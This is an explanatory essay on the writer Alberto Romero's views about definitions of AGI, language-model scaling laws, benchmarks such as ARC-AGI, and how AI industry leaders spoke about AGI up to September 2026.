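# Alberto Romero on AGI: definitions, scaling and the timelines of AI leaders

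## Romero, his newsletter and the background to the dispute

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who started his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, in June 2022. He often writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general range of human intellectual ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or recognize faces. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, and their leaders often say that it is only a few years away. Romero has argued about what would count as AGI, whether ever larger language models can reach it, and whether the people who predict it soon believe their own dates. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

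### Career and readership

Romero taught himself AI. In a Q&A with readers of The Algorithmic Bridge in October 2023, he said that in 2017 he read an article by Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and wanted to study AI. He took courses on Coursera and other online platforms, then got a job at a small startup in Spain. Three years later he began to write, partly because he had never liked to code. His newsletter bio calls him "a writer who once tried to be an engineer". The Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British publisher of philosophy essays and debates, also lists him as an analyst at the research firm CambrianAI. He has some technical grounding, but he comments on AI research from a distance. In the same Q&A he said that he knew no one in San Francisco personally and did not always have inside information, so he followed the companies' social media accounts, their conferences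 and their employees' hints. He thought the distance was an advantage, because people at the center of the industry find it hard to take off their "tech-colored glasses".

Romero's first audience was on Medium, a publishing platform that he later described as a content mill, where a writer with 100,000 followers can publish a piece that fewer than 1,000 people see. About 700 of his readers there followed him to Substack, where a writer keeps the mailing list. In The Algorithmic Bridge's launch post, published five months before ChatGPT came out, he wrote that his friends and family knew next to nothing about AI and he wanted to close that gap. Most of his examples were the ranking and recommendation systems behind Google, Spotify and TikTok. The post mentions AGI only as a goal that some companies pursue. He called the AI systems of the day "dumb" because they did not understand the world,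 to which they had no access, even though they solved simple tasks with impressive accuracy and found patterns in large amounts of data. He allowed that this might change.

The Algorithmic Bridge grew from 700 readers to 13,000 after a year and 26,000 after two, according to figures Romero gave on its second anniversary. In May 2025, he reported 37,000 readers and nearly 400,000 views a month in *Three-Year Birthday Offer*. Only a small part of that audience pays (1,140 people at the two-year mark), but by the third year it was enough for him to live on, which was his condition for continuing. He takes no advertising, sponsorship or partnerships, which frees him from one conflict of interest he often sees in others, though he still has to keep subscribers interested enough to renew.

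The public can check only part of what Romero has argued, because only paying subscribers get the full archive and many of the essays that bear on AGI stop partway for everyone else. *10 Controversial Things I Believe About AI That I Shouldn't Say Out Loud* breaks off before the first of the ten. His July 2025 attack on the industry, *I’m Losing All Trust in the AI Industry*, is free for three of its numbered parts and stops at the heading of the fourth, which concerns the hard problems of language models. In some cases, the free part of an essay gives his conclusion without the reasons for it.

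### A supporter with "pervasive skepticism"

The subtitle of that July 2025 essay is "As a supporter, I would love not to feel this way". Romero wrote there that he held no grudge against AI as a technology or an industry, and that he was happily paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. In *4 Optimistic Takes on the Future of AI* (2023), he had described a burst of optimism as a useful exercise against "my pervasive skepticism". He placed himself between the optimists and the pessimists, and guessed that people read him to learn about AI's problems. The 2023 essay responded to a prediction by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a favorite among people who believe in scale. Sutton expected AI researchers to understand intelligence well enough to create beings far more intelligent than people, within the lifetime of people alive today. Romero called this wishful thinking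 and said that if anyone was going to understand intelligence, he would bet on cognitive scientists.

He does not regard the two labels as contradictory. In an undated essay, *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*, he wrote that AI had a "non-trivial probability" of doing more harm than good on its current course, and also that, done well, it was among the best quests humanity had ever taken up. *The Misunderstood Role of AI Skeptics*, from 2025, draws the line more carefully. Romero separates critics who object on principle to any future built on technology, whom he thinks readers can ignore, from critics who share the hope and question how the industry is going about it. His models for the second group are the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan and the software engineer François Chollet. He counts himself among AI's most devoted users, and he still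 describes the belief that a near-divine superintelligence is around the corner as a symptom of people who have lost touch with reality. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.)

Romero has also admitted, in *10 Controversial Things I Believe About AI*, that he tends to avoid getting too close to any one view of a topic for fear of losing sight of the others. This habit makes him a fair reader of both camps, but it also means that someone determined could quote him on either side of most questions about AI, so the date of a statement matters a good deal.

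When a reader asked Romero in October 2023 when he expected AGI to arrive, he said he had no timeline, "not even to give you an interval". He could see reasons to think it was a few years off and why some people doubted it would come this century. He said the answer depended partly on the definition of AGI and partly on the biases of whoever was making the claim, since companies and well-known experts gain something from a confident date and he did not. Most of his later writing about AGI develops those two points. He was equally unwilling to put numbers on the danger that AI might escape human control. He told another reader that worrying about it was like worrying about the arrival of aliens, since nobody could say how or when it might happen. He still thought that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was important.

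### Where the term AGI came from

If the answer depends on the definition of AGI, the term's history is a reason to expect problems. By the 1990s, "AI" had come to cover many programs that each did one thing well, so people who wanted to discuss machines with broad abilities needed another name for them.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating machinery and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or resemble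 a brain. Gubrud cared about whether it could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* how the term spread by another route. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy colleagues, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it better than the other suggestions. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

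The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used the term "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that it implied other AI was weak, which seemed a needlessly rude way to describe a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue. He also objected that the philosopher John Searle had given "strong AI" a different meaning, a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided that argument and recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

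Goertzel acknowledged weaknesses in the new term. He wrote that no real intelligence is completely general, because every system is better at some problems than at others. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had also collected more than 70 definitions of "intelligence". The term caught on without an agreed test, and its definitions still conflict. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defined AGI when they said in September 2026 that it was here.

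### Scaling laws

The belief that AGI might be close comes in large part from two research papers about prediction error. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers score it by its loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3 on that token; at 20%, the loss is about 1.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss.

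A scaling law is a measured regularity in how the loss falls as the model, the data or the computing power grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known early set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, as long as neither data nor computing power held a model back, the loss followed a simple curve:

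L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that the team fitted to its results. Multiplying N by ten changes the loss by a factor of 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 16%. To halve the loss by adding parameters alone, a developer would need a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

The curve was exciting because it was regular. A company could train small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. However, the formula has no term for reasoning or any other ability. Romero and the believers in scale disagree about whether a lower loss brings general intelligence with it.

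The results from Kaplan's team also implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing power calls for a little over three times as much of each. This works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By the new rule, it needed about 3.5 trillion tokens.

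Hoffmann's team tested the rule by building a model to fit it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times its size but had seen far less text, for about the same computing cost. The team also fitted a fuller formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

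Both results are now out of date. Developers have since trained small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. But when Romero was starting out, the parameter count was the figure people quoted about a new model, and he published a false one for GPT-4.

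### After pre-training

The formulas describe pre-training, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers can also use more computing power while the model works on an answer, which researchers call test-time compute. The model might write out many intermediate steps, check them and start again, or it might produce many answers and pick one. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and its successor o3, learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, many of them in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with both more of this training and more test-time compute. Developers can therefore improve a model without making it larger, and "scaling" has had several meanings since 2024.

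Chollet, one of the skeptics Romero admires, holds that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills. A program can become excellent at a task through practice and be no better at learning the next one, so better answers to familiar kinds of problem may not amount to general intelligence. In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to measure this ability to learn. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, a shape might move until it hits a wall, or the largest object might change color. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge and hardly any language, and the second version makes the rules harder to combine. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, drops the worked examples.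 It puts the system into a small, unfamiliar environment, something like a video game without a manual, where it has to explore, discover the goal, learn how the environment works and plan its moves.

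## What would count as AGI

Romero declined to give a date for AGI in October 2023, partly because nobody had settled what the word meant. He put this more strongly in "Schrödinger's AGI", an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge that probably dates from 2023, since he treats GPT-4 as recent news. He had seen the acronym more often in the past year than in the previous ten combined, and could not find "a single point of agreement" among the people using it. Some thought AGI was decades away and others thought it had already come. He compared it to Schrödinger's cat, an animal in a thought experiment that quantum theory describes as both alive and dead until someone opens the box. He wrote that the "untameable blurriness" of AGI would keep people from knowing whether it existed.

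The comparison is slightly off, because opening the box settles how the cat is doing. But millions of people can already watch what the machines do, and they still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

The free part of the essay ends at the mention of the cat. In one sentence, Romero makes claims about words, evidence and consequences, and each needs its own support.

The claim about words is easy to confirm. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has collected some of the competing definitions. OpenAI alone has two: systems "generally smarter than humans", and "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind requires AI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires it to have every cognitive capability people have. Chollet defines AGI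 by how efficiently it learns new skills. Pennachin and Goertzel, whose book helped spread the term, described a program that controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

Even with this disagreement, people could tell whether AGI exists if each definition came with a good test, because a company could report which tests its model had passed. Economists could in principle check "most economically valuable work" job by job, but nobody knows how to test whether a program has worries. The AGI Society reviewed the proposed tests after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and concluded that none is generally accepted. These tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and a test named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus,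 a longtime critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, warns that even a perfect score on them would not prove AGI.

Romero cared most about the consequences, which he thought had already begun. The clearest example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company. Microsoft would lose some of its access to future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI, even though the term has no agreed meaning. Goldman (2025) wrote in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. She also cited a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring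 AI progress could complicate such a declaration.

### "No AGI is dumb at times"

In *Do You Want Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), Romero declared that no one had any idea what AGI was or when it would arrive. He nevertheless set one requirement for it in *What Did You Think Getting Closer to AGI Would Be Like?* (2024), published just after OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1. Under the heading "No AGI is dumb at times", he ruled out any system that struggles more than a five-year-old with some tasks and outdoes a PhD at others. He wrote that an AGI by definition shows "low variance", meaning that it is always as competent as a smart adult, even in areas where an adult would fail.

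Romero was thinking of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room, but do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess. He held that no general intelligence would show this pattern, because easy and hard things would all be "just stuff" to it.

By "low variance", Romero probably meant that an AGI must not fail at things an ordinary adult finds easy, however well it does on harder ones. In the next part of the essay, he separates a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do, from its floor, the easiest things it still gets wrong, and complains that o1 had raised the ceiling while the floor stayed "disturbingly low". Taken literally, low variance is the wrong measure. A program that failed every task equally would have no variance, and a model that learned to prove new theorems while its worst abilities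 stayed the same would count as further from AGI, because the gap between its best and worst had grown.

Peter Voss, who helped popularize the term AGI in the early 2000s, defined it as AI that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". The word "reliably" expresses much the same idea as Romero's. Goldman pointed out that someone still has to decide who counts as a competent human. Romero's "typical smart human adult" has the same problem.

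Someone who thinks AGI is too blurred to recognize can still know, up to a point, that it is never dumb. People who cannot say how many grains of sand make a heap still agree that one grain does not. The requirement never to be dumb also covers every possible task, so a single silly mistake would show that a machine is not AGI, but no number of successes would make people quite sure that it is. This is close to what Romero said about the cat. It is a charitable reconstruction, since he wrote "by definition" about a term that he had said nobody understood.

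### Research mathematics and ordinary software

The 2026 models are a good test of the requirement. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check it. Romero had already titled an August essay *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

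Astra's results are uneven. According to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society, it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether it can complete tasks by typing commands.

The figures resemble, but do not quite show, the profile Romero described of near-perfect mathematics alongside bungled computer work. The Navier–Stokes proof has to be left out because a different model generated it, and Romero's requirement applies to what one entity can do. The AGI Society raised the same objection to crediting Astra with the proof.

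A middling score on a hard test also doesn't prove that a model is ever sillier than a child. Someone who has never used a command line would fail most of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, so a model that fails 42.1% of them has fallen short at skilled work. To find out whether it is ever sillier than a child, someone would have to look at how it fails. Writing a program that runs a little too slowly is an ordinary professional failure, but describing a report as finished when half its pages are missing is much closer to what Romero means by "dumb".

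His own wording is stricter, since he wants an AGI to stay competent even where an adult would fail. Neither Astra nor any human meets that standard. Human ability is uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be a terrible cook, and nearly everyone falls for optical illusions. If we judged what is easy by what machines do easily, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers would count as easy, and almost everyone would be dumb at times.

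Romero partly answers this in the same passage, where he describes a human adult as "not being an AGI", so he is not claiming that people pass. He could add, though he does not there, that people's abilities are uneven only within limits, since the mathematician can still follow a recipe and notice a kitchen fire.

If people do not qualify, AGI no longer means AI with the general range of human ability, but something much closer to superintelligence. A system could do most people's jobs and still fall short. Romero can then defend a "no" for a long time, but that answer is of little use to a worried office worker.

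Romero gave that "no" in February 2026, after four researchers (a philosopher, a machine-learning scientist, a linguist and a cognitive scientist) had argued in the journal Nature that, by reasonable standards, the problem of creating AGI "has been solved". In *Weekly Top Picks #113* (2026), he sided with a co-founder of DeepMind who disagreed, and wrote that the gap between the two views was "itself the story". He gives his reasons only to paying subscribers. The consistency requirement could be one of them, though that is a guess. The phrase "by reasonable standards" suggests that the two sides could agree on every test result but disagree about how much a system can fail and still count as generally intelligent.

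Romero's title *AGI Is Already Here — It's Just Not Evenly Distributed* is poor evidence that he thinks AGI exists, because it playfully adapts a line about the future usually credited to the novelist William Gibson.

### The "plot" to kill the term

In *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI* (August 2025), Romero blamed the confusion on the leaders of the biggest technology companies, whom he accused of eroding a meaning that had once been "clear and consensual". He wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI had for years secretly defined AGI as an AI that could make $100 billion in profits. He considered OpenAI's public definition, which is based on economically valuable work, another departure from the original. Meta was working on "personal superintelligence", which he called an oxymoron. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said at the CES trade show that he was already "surrounded by superintelligence",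 which Romero took as erasing the difference between the smartest people and the smartest possible thing.

Romero inferred that the companies' common motive was money. In his account, AGI had justified enormous spending when they needed a grand vision, but it now made them look deluded to Washington and Wall Street, so they wanted to be rid of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun to say that AGI was not a very useful term. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, had warned in the New York Times that a fixation on it could leave the United States behind China. Romero thought the leaders might abandon AGI, "dissolve it into the status quo", or keep it forever out of reach. He gave his theory a 75–80% chance of being right, but admitted that he had "only breadcrumbs" to support it and that it might sound like a conspiracy theory.

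The definitions have shifted and the financial interest is obvious, but Romero's history is shaky. He treats the original meaning as clear and widely agreed, which is odd given that he could find no point of agreement two years earlier. He also dates the term to the early 2000s and leaves out Gubrud, whose 1997 definition depended largely on whether AI could do industrial and military work. "Economically valuable work" is closer to Gubrud's definition than to the science-fiction dream Romero thinks the executives betrayed.

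The evidence for a plot is even weaker. Greed explains the positions of both Microsoft and OpenAI without any plan between them. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, which is how Romero himself explains why Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, scoffed at such declarations.

Goldman had reported on the same retreat from the word "AGI" three days before Romero's essay, and her explanations were more mundane. GPT-5 had disappointed people earlier that month, and talk of AGI was raising expectations that the products could not meet. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told her that Altman wanted to avoid regulation. Romero considered the possibility that the leaders were giving up because AGI had proved hard but dismissed it as "a poor excuse", though it could still be the reason. A confidence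 of 75–80% seems fair for the claim that executives' use of the word follows their financial interest, but much too high for the claim that they share a plan to erase it.

### September 2026

A year later the industry was using the word again. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified, and added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Three days later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

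These statements count against the headline of Romero's essay. He had expected the term AGI to survive only as a relic of more idealistic times, but OpenAI used it to launch a product.

They fit his image of sugar in water much better. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman had been just as vague in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the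 previous one, Astra or the next one. Altman has suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang first announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On August 26 he told investors that the milestone made no sense, since AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Eleven days later he announced it again. Generality was supposed to set AGI apart from a chess program, so claiming AGI "for certain tasks" is a clear example of dissolving the term.

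OpenAI also left GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out. The benchmark is relevant because one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI is based on such work. If Brockman had named a test in advance and promised to accept the result, Romero's charge would have been much harder to defend.

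But if Romero says that executives kill the word "AGI" by dropping it and dissolve it by using it, nothing they do could count against him. The events of September support a narrower claim, that the companies use the word when it helps them and does them no harm, and avoid defining it. That does not show that they are insincere. Huang may sell more chips if people believe in AGI, but he would have the same interest if that belief were true. The four researchers in Nature also reached a similar conclusion seven months earlier, and they had no product to launch.

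The day after Brockman's briefing, Romero published *GPT-6 Astra: Too Good*, subtitled "The only test that we have left is reality". The title and subtitle praise the model and criticize benchmarks, but they don't settle whether he now accepts that AGI exists. In July he was still mocking GPT-5.6 for its ARC-AGI-3 score. If reality is the only test left, paid work is a better guide than puzzles, so the missing GDPval score matters more.

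### Toner's case for dropping the word

Toner explains the confusion without blaming anyone. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", a spread of related ideas that looked like a single point from far away. The vagueness did no harm when the term was new, because people only needed to distinguish AGI from programs that read zip codes or caught spam. But AI has improved unevenly, so today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If AI had progressed evenly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met the various definitions at about the same time. Some people now use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, while others mean an AI that could run civilization without people. Toner thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not.

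Toner and Romero both start from the uneven abilities of current AI systems. Romero concludes that the systems are not AGI, while Toner concludes that the question has no single answer. Her view better explains why informed people disagreed about the same models in 2026. It also weakens his case against the executives, because she too recommends giving up the word "AGI" and is unlikely to be doing so to please Wall Street.

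Romero's requirement could still be useful if people stopped using the term "AGI". A company deciding whether to leave an AI agent alone with its accounts needs to know the agent's worst performance more than its best, and "never fails at what an ordinary adult finds easy" describes something specific. Toner wants people to name specific milestones of this sort, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For those who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, she suggests "superintelligence", which she thinks is distant enough to serve that purpose. But Romero's examples from 2025 show that Meta and Huang were already stretching that word too.

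## Whether scaling language models is enough

In September 2021, Romero published an article in the online magazine Towards Data Science with the false headline *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*. It said that OpenAI's next model would be more than 500 times as large as GPT-3. He has since become much more impressed by what AI can do, but from 2022 on he has rejected the idea that scale alone leads to AGI.

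### The 100-trillion-parameter model

The number came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In Will Knight's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Wired, August 2021), Feldman said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. Knight was reporting on a new Cerebras system that could run a network with 120 trillion connections, about 100 times as many as the largest models then had. Feldman therefore had an interest in people expecting enormous models.

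Romero repeated the figure as news, but his article was more cautious about AGI than its headline. He wrote that no one knew how to build AGI or when it would come, and quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought that focusing on raw computing power "misses the point entirely".

The article got about 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, graphics comparing GPT-3 with a gigantic GPT-4 spread across social media, and two of them reached 5 million views on Twitter. Altman had denied the figure at an online meetup soon after the article appeared, but asked the audience to keep his remarks private. Romero published the denial in April 2022 and later added a disclaimer to the original article, which few people seem to have read.

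Romero apologized in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, written shortly before GPT-4's release, and called himself responsible for the claim going viral. He had taken Feldman at his word. He had also dropped "about" from the headline and changed "several years" to "a few years", which made the claim sound more certain and the model seem closer to release.

The number is also hard to believe on its own terms. By Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2 quadrillion tokens of text, more than 130 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

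6 × 10^14 × (2 × 10^15) = 1.2 × 10^30 operations

Common estimates of GPT-4's training compute are about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so the imaginary model would have needed about 60,000 times as much. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* put the cost of training a 1-trillion-parameter model at about $300 million and a 10-trillion-parameter one at about $30 billion. The cost rises a hundredfold because the amount of training text has to grow along with the model. Another tenfold increase in parameters would raise the cost to about $3 trillion.

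Romero could not have done this calculation in 2021, because Hoffmann's team had not yet published its rule. If OpenAI had trained the 100-trillion-parameter model on only the 300 billion tokens it used for GPT-3, training would have cost about nine times as much as it did for GPT-4, which is expensive but imaginable. However, the model would have had only one training token for every 333 parameters, and most of its size would have been wasted.

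OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size. The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* reports a leaked figure of about 1.76 trillion parameters, divided among eight smaller networks. If the leak is right, the viral number was about 57 times the model's actual size.

### Against "scale is all you need"

In *Ultra-Large AI Models Are Over* (2022), Romero said he did not believe the slogan "scale is all you need", though he acknowledged how far scaling had taken the field. The lack of new ideas bothered him. He wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had to invent ways of reaching space, whereas AI companies had "blindly followed a predefined path" without knowing whether it led anywhere.

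That is only partly fair, because the companies did have Kaplan's curves to go on, though these measured prediction and not general intelligence. The title was also premature, since GPT-4 came out five months later, apparently about ten times the size of GPT-3, and OpenAI went on to build the even larger GPT-4.5.

In *ChatGPT Killed the Old AI* (August 2023), Romero named a lack of substantial improvement in algorithms since 2017 as one of three hurdles for the field, along with shortages of chips and data. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Romero didn't call the period since then a drought, because the transformer "keeps on giving", but he thought the design's well-known limitations were far from solved.

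Later research mostly supports him on the algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the transformer with a huge gain over the networks it replaced, one that grows with scale, and describes Hoffmann's rule as correcting a mistake. But the field can improve without new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, though it warns that different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

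In July 2024, Romero was still looking beyond ordinary chatbots. In *Google's Math System is the Most Important AI News This Year*, he celebrated DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had helped score enough points for a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He pointed out that the best language models still treated 9.9 as smaller than 9.11.

### Thirteen days in December 2024

On December 7, 2024, in response to o1, Romero wrote that "fundamental elements are missing" from the companies' approach to intelligence. He expected the new scaling laws, for test-time compute, to surprise many people and then reach a ceiling before AGI, as he thought the old ones had. He found the alternatives that Chollet and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li were pursuing at least as appealing.

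He also wrote that AGI was no closer, meaning that his expected date for it had not changed. He thought every year since OpenAI proved the GPT concept had brought "exactly one year of progress". He hadn't decided whether the new scaling laws would bring AGI sooner or turn out to be a detour.

On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, and Romero told readers to "update everything you think you know about AI". The scores he cited in *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* explain his excitement:

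| Test | Task | o3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | o1: 48.9% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | Rating of 2727 | OpenAI's chief scientist: 2665 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96.7% | Often one question missed |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.7% | PhDs in their own field: about 70% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard unpublished mathematics | 25.2% | Earlier models: about 2% |
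| ARC-AGI-1 | Unfamiliar grid puzzles | 87.5% | o1: 32% |

The ARC-AGI score affected Romero most, because for months he had praised the puzzles as something most people could solve and AI could not. He said his earlier beliefs would not survive. He also said he had seen this coming with o1, which is hard to reconcile with his statement thirteen days earlier that o1 was no clear milestone.

He revised his view less than his headline suggested. Three days later, *8 Insights to Make Sense of OpenAI o3* (2024) had the heading "The scaling laws of inference-time compute work", so he was by then convinced that using more compute on each answer improved results. Another heading repeated his claim that no general intelligence is dumb at times. He had noticed that o3 solved FrontierMath problems but still failed some ARC-AGI puzzles, and he did not know whether new obstacles would appear. He did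 not withdraw his prediction of a ceiling in the article.

Believers in scale and skeptics could both find support in the ARC-AGI result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing and removed roughly half of the failures. Yet Chollet argued in the same report that GPT-4 could not have reached such a score with any amount of computing. In his view, an ordinary language model retrieves routines it stored in training, while o3 searches for a new combination of them as it works. He concluded that "further progress is about new ideas". If he is right, test-time compute became worth scaling only after researchers changed how the model used it.

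OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 model it released in April 2025 was different from the December version, and Romero later called the released model worse. He blamed its conversion into a chatbot, arguing that an AI that had learned to think in its own way lost ability when it had to use human language. That may be part of it, but the December version had also trained on most of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles and had a very large computing budget. ARC Prize later estimated that the December version's best score cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

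### GPT-5 and the two meanings of a slowdown

In August 2025, just before GPT-5 came out, Romero defended scaling against people who had declared it finished. He wrote in *GPT-5: OpenAI’s Flagship Model Faces Great Expectations* that it "never stopped working", even in pre-training. He attributed the smaller gains from larger base models to the exhaustion of easily available internet text, shortages of chips and power, and the limits of the transformer. Companies had therefore moved their effort to reasoning models. He still thought that criticisms of the transformer, and of models that learn only superficially, were valid and would remain so after GPT-5.

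The defense is hard to reconcile with his statement in December 2024 that the pre-training laws had reached their ceiling. Both claims can be true only if "ceiling" means the point where a larger model stops being worth the money. He also wrote as if people had once expected better than proportional returns from scale. Kaplan's formula predicts less than proportional returns, since cutting a model's loss by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase in parameters. Smaller gains per dollar are therefore not evidence that the formula has failed.

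Romero called GPT-4.5 a commercial failure because it was slow, expensive and no better on benchmarks, but he did not consider it a technical failure. He cited reporting by The Information that OpenAI had struggled to give the chat version strong reasoning abilities. By his account, OpenAI had planned to release a large model with both broad knowledge and good reasoning as GPT-5, but settled for GPT-4.5 when the model fell short.

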